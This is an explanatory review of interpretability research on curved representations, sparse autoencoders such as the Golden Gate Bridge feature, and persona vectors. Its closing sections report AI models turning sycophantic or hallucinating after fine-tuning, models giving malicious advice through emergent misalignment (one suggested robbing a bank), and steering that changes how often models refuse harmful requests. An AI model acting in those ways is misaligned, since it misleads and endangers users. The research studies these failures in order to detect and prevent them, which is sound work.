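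Tiblias and colleagues compared how well seven shapes fit models' representations in questions about dates, times of day, durations, frequencies and historical events. Circles, lines and clusters were each the best fit for some topics. The best shape for each topic was consistent across models from three families, but it could change when a different question followed the same facts. The errors for different shapes were often close, and the method can only pick the best of the shapes it is given.

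Adding noise to the fitted subspaces made the models worse at answering the questions, while the same amount of noise in random subspaces had almost no effect. This is evidence that the models use information in the fitted subspaces. But noise disrupts a line or a cluster as easily as a circle, so the test does not show that the shape itself matters.

### Why a straight steering vector leaves a curve

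On the seven-point circle, the vector from Monday to Thursday is (−1.90, 0.43). Adding half of it to Monday gives (0.05, 0.22), a point near the centre that is between 0.8 and 1.2 from every day. The point halfway along the arc is only 0.45 from Tuesday and Wednesday and much further from the other days. Adding the full vector to Monday gives Thursday, but adding it to other days doesn't move them forward by three. Adding it to Tuesday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is outside the circle and closer in angle to Thursday than to Friday.

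Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested steering along the curve instead. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages. In layer 28 of 32, they averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities. Then they moved the activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the first curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the outputs were from the second curve.

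| Answers | Deviation, along the curve | Deviation, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday along the curve. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle of some paths unrelated words became more likely than any single answer. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. The resulting paths were closer to the activation curve than straight lines were. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77 for these paths and 0.42 for straight lines.

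Steering in a straight line can also change a property meant to stay fixed. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict numbers with about the same mean and spread. They then tried to raise the mean from 300 to 500 by adding half the difference between the average activations for means of 300 and 700. The mean moved, but the predictions became much more spread out. Steering along the curve kept the spread closer to its original value.

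These gains are limited to intermediate values, because the two paths that Wurgaft and colleagues compare begin and end at the same activations. Following the curve therefore does not help someone who only wants to change Monday to Thursday. The method also requires examples with known, ordered values. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that steering is generally unreliable because it treats curved representations as flat, but they did not test behaviours such as sycophancy or refusal, for which nobody has established a suitable curve.

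### A ring or seven separate states

A smooth curve through the averages for the seven days includes points between the days, and it is unclear what those points represent. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday on the circle and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. This suggested that the circle represents time continuously.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, present strong evidence against this. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a time of day shifted a weekday's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. When the model completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large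 change along a direction outside the circle's plane made it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so the model stores the time of day elsewhere.

With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed close to the angle of one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even. Points between days therefore do not represent uncertainty about the day either.

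Gupta and colleagues repeated the steering along the curve in layer 2 instead of layer 28. The outputs now stayed almost constant near each day and switched quickly in between. They conclude that the transitions in layer 28 were smooth because so little computation remained after it. Small changes to the activation also affected later layers least when it was near one of the seven days, as one would expect if the days are separate states. But part of this pattern came from the model's scores for the weekday words, and low sensitivity may not identify the states a model normally uses.

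These results do not contradict the circular order of the days. They also may not apply to concepts such as colour or the mean of a list of numbers, which do have intermediate values.

### What remains of the linear representation hypothesis

Engels and colleagues treat the circle as a single feature, although a defender of the strong hypothesis could argue that it is just two directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine. They do so because the cosine and sine do not vary independently, and neither is a concept that people would name. They accept that the circle is linear in the broader sense of lying in a small linear subspace.

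The board representation in the Othello-playing network looked nonlinear until researchers relabelled black and white stones as "mine" and "yours". To see why the labels matter, let s be 1 for a stone that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's stone, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A stone is black when s × t = 1. If the network stores s and t along separate directions, the black cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the white ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, but a nonlinear probe can compute the product. The success of a nonlinear probe may therefore only mean that the researchers chose the wrong labels, so it is not enough reason to give up on directions.

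Linear probes can detect more concepts when a model represents an ordered quantity along a curve rather than a straight line. If years lie on a curve that bends through several dimensions, a linear probe's output can peak in the 1970s, whereas on a straight line it could only rise or fall steadily with the year. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) found such a curve in Llama 2 7B using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books. Linear probes could roughly pick out individual decades, and steering along the curve influenced the release years that the model gave.

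No number of circles could refute the weak hypothesis, which would fail only if the apparent directions for truth, refusal and other concepts all turned out to be something else. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, use the name "weak linear representation hypothesis" for a more specific claim:

h = Σ aⱼcⱼ + Σ pᵣ

The first sum contains ordinary directions cⱼ with strengths aⱼ. Each pᵣ is a point on a circle or other shape in its own subspace, which is nearly perpendicular to the others. The claim is informative because it requires the subspaces to be small and their contents to combine by addition. Requiring only that a curve lie in some subspace would not be enough, because any seven points fit into six dimensions.

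This version would be wrong if the surrounding text rotated or distorted the circle of weekdays, because the representation would then not be a simple sum. Data that Gupta and colleagues collected for another purpose can test this. They took passages of web text that ended in a weekday and substituted each of the other six days. Changing the passage mainly moved all seven points together, as expected for a sum, but sometimes also changed the size of the circle, which a sum would not do. Subtracting the average of each passage's seven points reduced the scatter around each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. If the scatter had been independent for each day, the subtraction would have reduced it only to about 0.60.

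In 2024, Csordás and colleagues found a clear counterexample in small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence. The networks distinguished positions in the sequence by the size of the stored vectors rather than their direction, and no set of separate subspaces could isolate the positions. Nobody has shown that large language models store anything important this way.

Mackey and colleagues also propose a way to estimate how much of an activation is made up of plain directions. When a direction's strength changes slightly, the activation moves along that direction. On a circle centred on zero, a slight change moves the activation at right angles to its current position. At Tuesday, (0.62, 0.78), it moves along (−0.78, 0.62), and the dot product of the two is 0. Projecting an activation onto the directions in which it can move should therefore keep the plain directions and remove the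 circular features.

In a small network trained both to add numbers modulo 53 and to copy a list of numbers, keeping only this projection preserved copying and reduced addition to chance. Keeping only the remainder did the reverse. The researchers then applied the method to three language models and measured how well a tool called the J-lens could recover relevant words from each part. In Qwen2.5 7B, the projection alone matched or beat the full activation on all six sets of tests. In OLMo-2 7B, the remainder did better on arithmetic, and in LLaMA-3.2 3B, removing either part made the arithmetic results worse. Most of the readable content thus seems to lie along plain directions, and arithmetic is the main exception. However, the J-lens is a linear map, so it may be better at reading straight features than curved ones.

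## The Golden Gate Bridge feature and learned dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, without being given any concepts in advance. The best-known entry, from a dictionary for Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, represents the Golden Gate Bridge. In May 2024, Anthropic amplified this entry and put the resulting model online for 24 hours, and it brought up the bridge in reply to most questions.

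### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two layers, designed to separate features in superposition by learning more directions than the activation has dimensions. Its encoder turns an activation h into a strength zᵢ for each entry, and its decoder adds up the entries in proportion to those strengths:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = b₀ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

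Here dᵢ is the direction of entry i, eᵢ is the direction along which the encoder reads it, the b terms are learned offsets, and ĥ is the reconstructed activation. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The directions usually have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

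Suppose each activation vector has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the dictionary has three entries, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder computes z_A = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), z_B = ReLU(h₂ − 2h₁) and z_C = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 2).

| Activation | A | B | C | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | (0, 2) | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 5 | (3, 4) | 0 |
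| (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1.6, 0.8) | 0.2 |

The activation (3, 4) is also 3A + 4B, but that sum has a total strength of 7 instead of 5, so the penalty is smaller with C alone. The penalty also causes shrinkage, which means that training produces strengths that are too low. For example, if λ is 1, lowering the strength of C from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the error but removes 0.5 from the penalty.

Newer variants avoid shrinkage by limiting the number of active entries without penalising their size. A Top-k autoencoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each entry a learned threshold, keeps any strength above it unchanged and sets the others to zero. If the encoder produces 5, 3 and 0.4, ReLU keeps all three, Top-k with k = 2 keeps 5 and 3, and JumpReLU with a threshold of 4 for every entry keeps only 5. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU gives the most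 accurate reconstructions for a given number of active entries, but needs the most tuning. Top-k is easier to set up, and k is usually between 32 and 150.

Training produces unlabeled vectors. To label an entry, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. They then ask a model to predict, from the description alone, where the entry will be active in other text, and score the label by how good the predictions are. This procedure doesn't test the effect of changing the entry's strength, so a label with a perfect score could still be wrong about that effect.

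### The bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The variation a dictionary misses can greatly affect a model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

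Templeton and colleagues chose the entries for the bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure because they were easy to interpret, and they say these four are not representative. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 passages that activated the bridge entry matched its label. Passages that activated the entry strongly matched well, while passages about other bridges and other San Francisco sights activated it more weakly. The entry also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. On average, it was the most active entry for the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages.

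A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that when the entry is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. This is compatible with the ratings if weak activity is much more common than strong activity. But it means the label describes the entry only when it is strongly active.

To amplify an entry, Templeton and colleagues fixed its strength at a chosen value c for every token and left the unreconstructed part of the activation alone. This changes the activation by

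(c − zᵢ)dᵢ

so it is the same as adding a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. With the bridge entry at ten times its highest observed strength, the model said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. In the public demonstration, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model advised a user with $10 to spend it on driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

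Anthropic called this a "precise, surgical change", but setting an entry to ten times its natural maximum is a crude test of what it does in ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues usually had to go beyond the natural range to get interesting results, and at around 100 times the maximum the model typically produced nonsense. Two of their other experiments are more informative. In the first, they studied an entry that was active on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When they amplified it, the model reported an error in correct code, and when they made it strongly negative, the model gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. In the second, they set entries to zero one at a time while the model completed "John feels" after John had said he wanted to be alone. The two entries that most increased the likelihood of "sad" relative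 to "happy" had labels about wanting to be alone and about sadness. This test only removed activity that was already there, so it is better evidence about normal processing than amplifying entries is.

They also tried steering with a difference in means in seven cases where steering with a dictionary entry had worked. The difference in means mostly failed, but they had calculated it from only one or two examples of each kind. On AxBench, with 72 examples of each kind, it steered better than dictionary entries. Dictionaries may therefore have an advantage mainly when examples are scarce.

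### Unused, missing and split entries

Many entries in a large dictionary are dead, which Templeton and colleagues defined as inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of entries were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with only about 12 million working entries. If an entry's encoder value is negative for every input, ReLU sets that value to zero and small changes to the encoder have no effect, so training has no signal for reviving the entry. A common remedy is to reinitialize dead entries using activations that the dictionary reconstructs badly.

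Dictionaries also miss concepts that the model has learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had an entry depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. The chance was about even when the concept's frequency was roughly one divided by the number of working entries, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working entries to have an even chance of inclusion. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every feature with their method would take more computing power than training the model had.

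A larger dictionary adds new concepts and also divides some of those in a smaller one. Researchers call this division feature splitting. The smallest dictionary had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Splitting can help, for example if an entry for "bank" becomes separate entries for investment banks and river banks. But it makes the level of detail depend on the dictionary size the researchers chose, so the number of entries about a topic is weak evidence of how the model divides it up.

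Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting with probes limited to a few dictionary entries. The probes used public dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models to detect words beginning with a particular letter. For L, a probe using two entries did much better than a probe using one, which suggests that the concept was split across two entries. For N, a second entry made little difference.

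### The entry that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues also described a less obvious failure called absorption. In an example from Barez and colleagues, an entry for words that start with S may be inactive on "short" because a more specific entry for that word activates instead.

A small calculation shows why training encourages this. Suppose most words beginning with S have the activation (1, 0) and "short" has (1, 1), where the second number identifies the word itself. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both activations perfectly:

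| Dictionary | Other S words | "short" | Total strength for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 × first entry | 1 × first entry + 1 × second entry | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 × first entry | 1.41 × second entry | 1.41 |

The first dictionary keeps the letter and the word separate, as a person would want. The second has a lower penalty and uses fewer active entries, so all the common training methods favor it. Its first entry looks like a detector for the letter S but does not activate on "short", and the entry's label would not reveal this exception.

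A linear probe for the letter still works because it gives 1 for both kinds of word. Researchers can therefore detect absorption by looking for words on which the probe responds, the expected entry does not, and another active entry points partly along the probe's direction. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in dictionaries that were larger or had fewer active entries. Since the sparsity requirement causes absorption, training longer on the same objective is unlikely to solve it.

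### The same data with a different seed

A random seed sets a network's starting values. If a dictionary listed the features a model really uses, its entries should not depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on an MLP in Pythia 160M in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two dictionaries with 32,768 entries each on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed.

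The order of entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each entry in one dictionary with one in the other to give the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. They counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of entries met this standard, and 30% did in Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries. The similarities formed a high group and a low group, so the results probably do not depend much on the exact cut-off.

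They then trained more dictionaries for Pythia. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an average dictionary's entries appeared in none of the others. Some of the unshared entries had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. The entry paired with it in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. Someone who searches a single dictionary for a concept such as deception might miss an entry that another seed would have produced.

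Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries and those with more active entries overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. Dictionaries trained with the older penalty on total strength were more stable than Top-k ones. Earlier studies of small dictionaries for GPT-2 reported overlaps above 90%. Some apparent agreement between dictionaries may result from a shared seed. One study matched entries between dictionaries for neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, but the dictionaries' makers at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same seed for every layer.

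The entries a dictionary learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million activations. Only 2% of entries closely matched for a dictionary trained on 5 million activations, and 29% for one trained on 50 million.

### Why several dictionaries can fit

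This instability has two possible explanations. One is that a single best dictionary exists but training often stops at a worse one. Paulo and Belrose favour an explanation of this kind because the loss has many local minima, points where any small change increases the loss. The other is that several dictionaries are equally good, so even perfect training could produce any of them.

A circle illustrates the second possibility. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the dictionary has the four entries (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Every point on the circle is then a weighted sum of at most two entries. For example, the point at 30 degrees is 0.87 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1). If we rotate all four entries by any angle, the new dictionary still reconstructs every point perfectly, with the same average total strength. The loss is therefore the same for infinitely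 many dictionaries, all of which span the plane containing the circle.

Something similar may happen in real models. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the dictionary entries that varied between seeds clustered in small subspaces that stayed the same. The varying entries also contributed little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions. If this is generally true, researchers could have more confidence in the subspace than in any single entry in it.

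Ghosh and colleagues also proved that a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of the data will, as the data grow, converge on the same directions as one trained on all of it if four conditions hold:

1. Both use the same training objective.
2. The average loss on each sample approaches the average over all possible activations.
3. Training comes ever closer to the best dictionary for its sample.
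4. Apart from the order of the entries, only one dictionary minimises the true average loss.

More data can help with the second and third conditions but cannot make the fourth true. In the circle example, the fourth condition fails no matter how many points we collect.

Barez and colleagues explain that if a fixed list of directions generated the activations, then according to classical theory one could recover that list when the directions are close enough to perpendicular. Otherwise, different sums of directions can give the same activation. Adding D = (0.8, 0.6) to the dictionary in the first example would allow (1.4, 1.4) to be written as either C + D or 1.4A + 1.4B, each using two entries.

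A standard result in signal processing shows how strict such conditions can be. If no two entries have a cosine similarity above μ, ignoring its sign, then a sum of k entries has no alternative with as few entries, provided that

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

With 20 active entries, μ must be below 1/39, or about 0.026. Among 65,536 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, at least one pair must have a similarity of 0.020 or more, so even a perfectly arranged dictionary of this common size would barely meet the condition. With 300 active entries, the limit on μ would be 0.0017, which no dictionary of this size could meet. Failing the condition removes the guarantee but does not prove that alternatives exist. Barez and colleagues think high similarity is probably unavoidable in large language models, and recommend describing a dictionary as one valid approximation rather than as the model's true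 features.

### Tests of usefulness

A dictionary that is not unique could still be useful, and in 2025 several groups tested whether dictionaries help with practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on dictionary entries instead of raw activations. They chose conditions where they expected these probes to have an advantage, such as scarce data, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. Dictionary probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

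Smith, who had questioned the strong feature hypothesis in 2024, and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the activations did better than probes on dictionary entries, and the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The probe's advantage is perhaps unsurprising for a known concept with labelled examples. The dictionary discards part of the activation, and its entries are trained to reduce reconstruction error, while a probe can use everything in the activation that helps to detect the concept.

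SAEBench, a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, combines several tests so that researchers don't have to rely on reconstruction and sparsity alone. Barez and colleagues report that improvements in those two measures don't reliably lead to better results elsewhere. The table lists eight SAEBench tests and what Ghosh and colleagues found when they trained dictionaries on 5 to 50 million activations instead of 500 million.

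| Test | What it measures | Effect of using less data |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How well the model predicts text from reconstructed activations | Slightly worse with 5 million, otherwise very small |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single entry can detect a given concept | Small |
| Absorption | Whether other entries take over part of a concept | Often better |
| Automatic interpretation | How well labels predict activity | Mixed |
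| Removal of a spurious correlation | Whether deleting a few entries removes a misleading cue from a classifier | Mixed |
| Targeted perturbation | Whether deleting the entries for one class leaves others unaffected | Very small |
| RAVEL | Whether one attribute can change without affecting others | Mixed |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing entries removes knowledge of one subject only | Varied widely |

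Two dictionaries that share almost no entries can therefore do about equally well on many of these tests. A good score does not show that a dictionary's entries are the right ones, or even that another dictionary would contain them.

High label scores can also be misleading. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers with random weights, and the labels scored about as well as those for trained transformers. One likely reason is that a random network's activations still contain information about the input word, so an entry can respond to one kind of word and get an accurate label. A high score therefore shows that the entry follows a describable pattern in the text, but the pattern may have nothing to do with what the model has learned. Ghosh and colleagues found that selecting training activations to be as different from each other as possible raised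 label scores in 79% of comparisons with random selection, but made the reconstructions less accurate.

### Labels that do not predict effects

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*) repeated the main experiments from Claude 3 Sonnet with public dictionaries for Llama 3.1. They found interpretable entries and could steer the model with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing entries on similar themes.

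*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports a clearer mismatch between an entry's label and its effect in Qwen3-1.7B. The entry was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on text in which an AI system states its limitations. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Strong amplification of the entry reduced this rate to zero, although one would expect from the label that it would stay high. At half that strength, the model instead answered in the style of a contemplative philosopher.

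Only a minority of those philosophical answers were fully coherent. Pushing a similarly labeled entry in Gemma 2 2B in the negative direction gave a cleaner result, replacing the disclaimers with fluent text about what "we" think. These are only two examples, and a search through 50 entries in Qwen found no other coherent change of style, because the text deteriorated before the push was strong enough to produce one. The usual automatic checks for repetition missed this deterioration, so other steering studies may have counted damaged text as a success.

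Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found an effect that tests of single entries would miss. They suppressed three nearly perpendicular entries related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left a recipe for tomato soup and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three produced sentences with placeholders instead of content, even though none of the labels relates to anything a soup recipe needs. Placeholders appeared in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions disturbed the activations by a similar amount.

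Such mismatches may be common. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite work by Arad and colleagues, who found that the entries that best detect a concept are rarely the ones that best produce it. This suggests that entries for steering should be chosen by their effects on the output. The mismatch may also explain why steering on AxBench improved so much when Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled data to choose and describe entries.

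### Finding concepts nobody had thought of

People who still use dictionaries often reply that these tests evaluate dictionaries on the wrong task. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, a 2025 paper by Peng and colleagues, states the argument in its title. If researchers already know which concept they are looking for and have examples of it, a probe or distributed alignment search is more direct. But a dictionary can suggest concepts that nobody had thought to collect examples of.

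There is some evidence that learned dictionaries can reveal things researchers did not think to look for. While studying an example of deception, Templeton and colleagues noticed an active entry for inner conflict, which they say they might not have predicted. Kantamneni and colleagues found an entry that indicated whether sentences were grammatical more accurately than the official labels of a standard dataset, which exposed mistakes in the dataset. Templeton and colleagues also argue that using a dictionary would have avoided the mistaken assumption that the Othello network represents stones as black and white. But Robert Aizi, whose report they cite, found only 9 of 180 board features with sparse autoencoders, so a dictionary might also have missed the correct representation.

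Researchers can also use dictionaries to study texts rather than models. In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) used them to find the topics in collections of documents. Standard methods describe a topic as a list of words that often occur together, whereas theirs uses the labels of dictionary entries. For Phillis Wheatley's poem "On Being Brought from Africa to America", both methods found a religious topic. The standard method's other two topics were broad poetic themes, while the new method identified the poem's historical context and its concern with race. Across eight collections, a language model consistently judged the new topics better. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the negative results on other tasks but consider them less important here, because their method requires only that some concepts be directions.

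Instability also matters less when researchers use a dictionary only to suggest ideas. If an entry points to an unexpected concept, they can collect examples, train a probe and intervene, and the result no longer depends on the seed. Instability remains a problem when a safety audit uses a missing entry as reassurance. Dictionaries omit rare concepts, and more than half of the entries can change with the seed, so the absence of an entry for deception is weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

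Some researchers are trying to make dictionaries more stable. Marks and colleagues trained two dictionaries from different seeds together and rewarded them for agreeing. Fel and colleagues, working on image models, required every entry to be a weighted average of real activations, which leaves training fewer directions to choose from. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, instead added a penalty for similar entries:

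loss = ‖ĥ − h‖ / ‖h‖ + λ Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)²

The penalty sums over pairs of different dictionary entries. The researchers fixed the resulting dictionary in the middle of Gemma 2 2B and trained the model further so that it could work with all its activations passing through the dictionary. The penalty made changes to single entries more precise without significantly changing the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems. In a problem about how many pages Mike writes in a year, the researchers replaced the entry for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model wrote about Aquaman but still arrived at the right answer, 624.

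This approach changes the model to suit the dictionary, so it cannot show which dictionary was right for the original model. The penalty also would not determine which dictionary is right in the case of the circle, because rotating all the entries together leaves the angles between them unchanged.

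## Character traits and emotions during training and across models

After researchers find a direction for a character trait in a model, developers often train the model further, and they eventually replace it. The direction would be far more useful if it kept its meaning through these changes. Researchers could then use it to check whether new training had made the model more sycophantic, for example, or reuse it in the next model instead of searching again.

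### From a description to a direction

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. These are directions for character traits, and the first three were evil, sycophancy and hallucination. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set out the steps:

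1. Write some instructions that tell the model to show the trait and others that tell it to do the opposite, such as being evil and being harmless.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of instruction. One question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet that is full of cash.
3. Have another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard answers that are incoherent or ignore the instruction.
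4. Average the residual stream in one layer over the words of the remaining answers, and subtract the average for the opposite trait from the average for the trait.

The result is a difference in means, as in contrastive activation addition, but the model generates its own examples, so researchers don't have to collect questions with labelled answers.

Researchers can track a trait through training by comparing readings along its vector before and after. If the average reading on neutral questions rises from 2 to 8 along the sycophancy vector, the model has probably become more sycophantic. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that Chen and colleagues' vectors predicted and controlled the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produced. They suggest that one direction might be enough to capture these changes because fine-tuning can have the effect of adding a constant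 vector b to the residual stream. If b = αv, fine-tuning is equivalent to steering with v on every input.

Developers can use the same vectors to filter training data. For example, they could remove answers that score unusually high along the sycophancy vector before training. This only protects against traits that someone has made a vector for.

### Steering during training

Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, in which developers add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Suppose a model has a reading of 2 for sycophancy, and the training answers are what a model with a reading of 10 would write. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the reading approaches 10. If developers add 8 along the vector during training, the reading is already 10, so fine-tuning should change the weights less. When they stop adding the vector,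 the reading should return to about 2.

In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, two of the method's inventors applied preventative steering to learning new facts and to harmless data. They recommend it because it preserves scores on MMLU, the exam benchmark. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also preserves refusal of harmful requests. They fine-tuned three chat models on answers that showed sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait's score to between 89% and 100%. They then repeated the training with preventative steering at strengths up to 3. The table shows the trait's score at the highest strength and the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

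| Model | Trait | Trait score with steering | Attack success without steering | Attack success with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

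Steering only partly prevented the traits, and the hallucination vector affected refusal much more than hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had eroded refusal and steering counteracted this. A model that learns to invent answers may also learn to answer when it should decline, so the "hallucination" vector may partly represent answering rather than declining.

The side effects of the sycophancy vector were smaller and depended on the test. In the larger Qwen model, the harmfulness score fell from 67% to 61% on one benchmark, while compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on another. For each model and trait, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength changed. Tang and colleagues therefore conclude that stable MMLU scores do not show that safety is unaffected. They ran each condition only once, so some of the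 smaller differences may be due to chance.

A stronger vector might prevent more of the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which uses preventative steering as a baseline for a newer method, tried strengths of 1 and 5, and 5 worked better.

### Features behind broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

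To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million entries, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They measured how active each entry was on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They then steered the model with each of these and kept the ten with the largest effect on misbehaviour.

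Wang and colleagues call the most effective entry the "toxic persona". It was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misbehaviour. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Because they chose the ten entries for their effects on the test questions, those effects may be somewhat inflated. But chance is unlikely to explain the result, since the entries worked in several fine-tuned models.

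The toxic persona explains only part of the misbehaviour. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with an entry for sarcasm did produce factual errors. No single entry reproduced the mixture of misbehaviour that any fine-tuned model showed.

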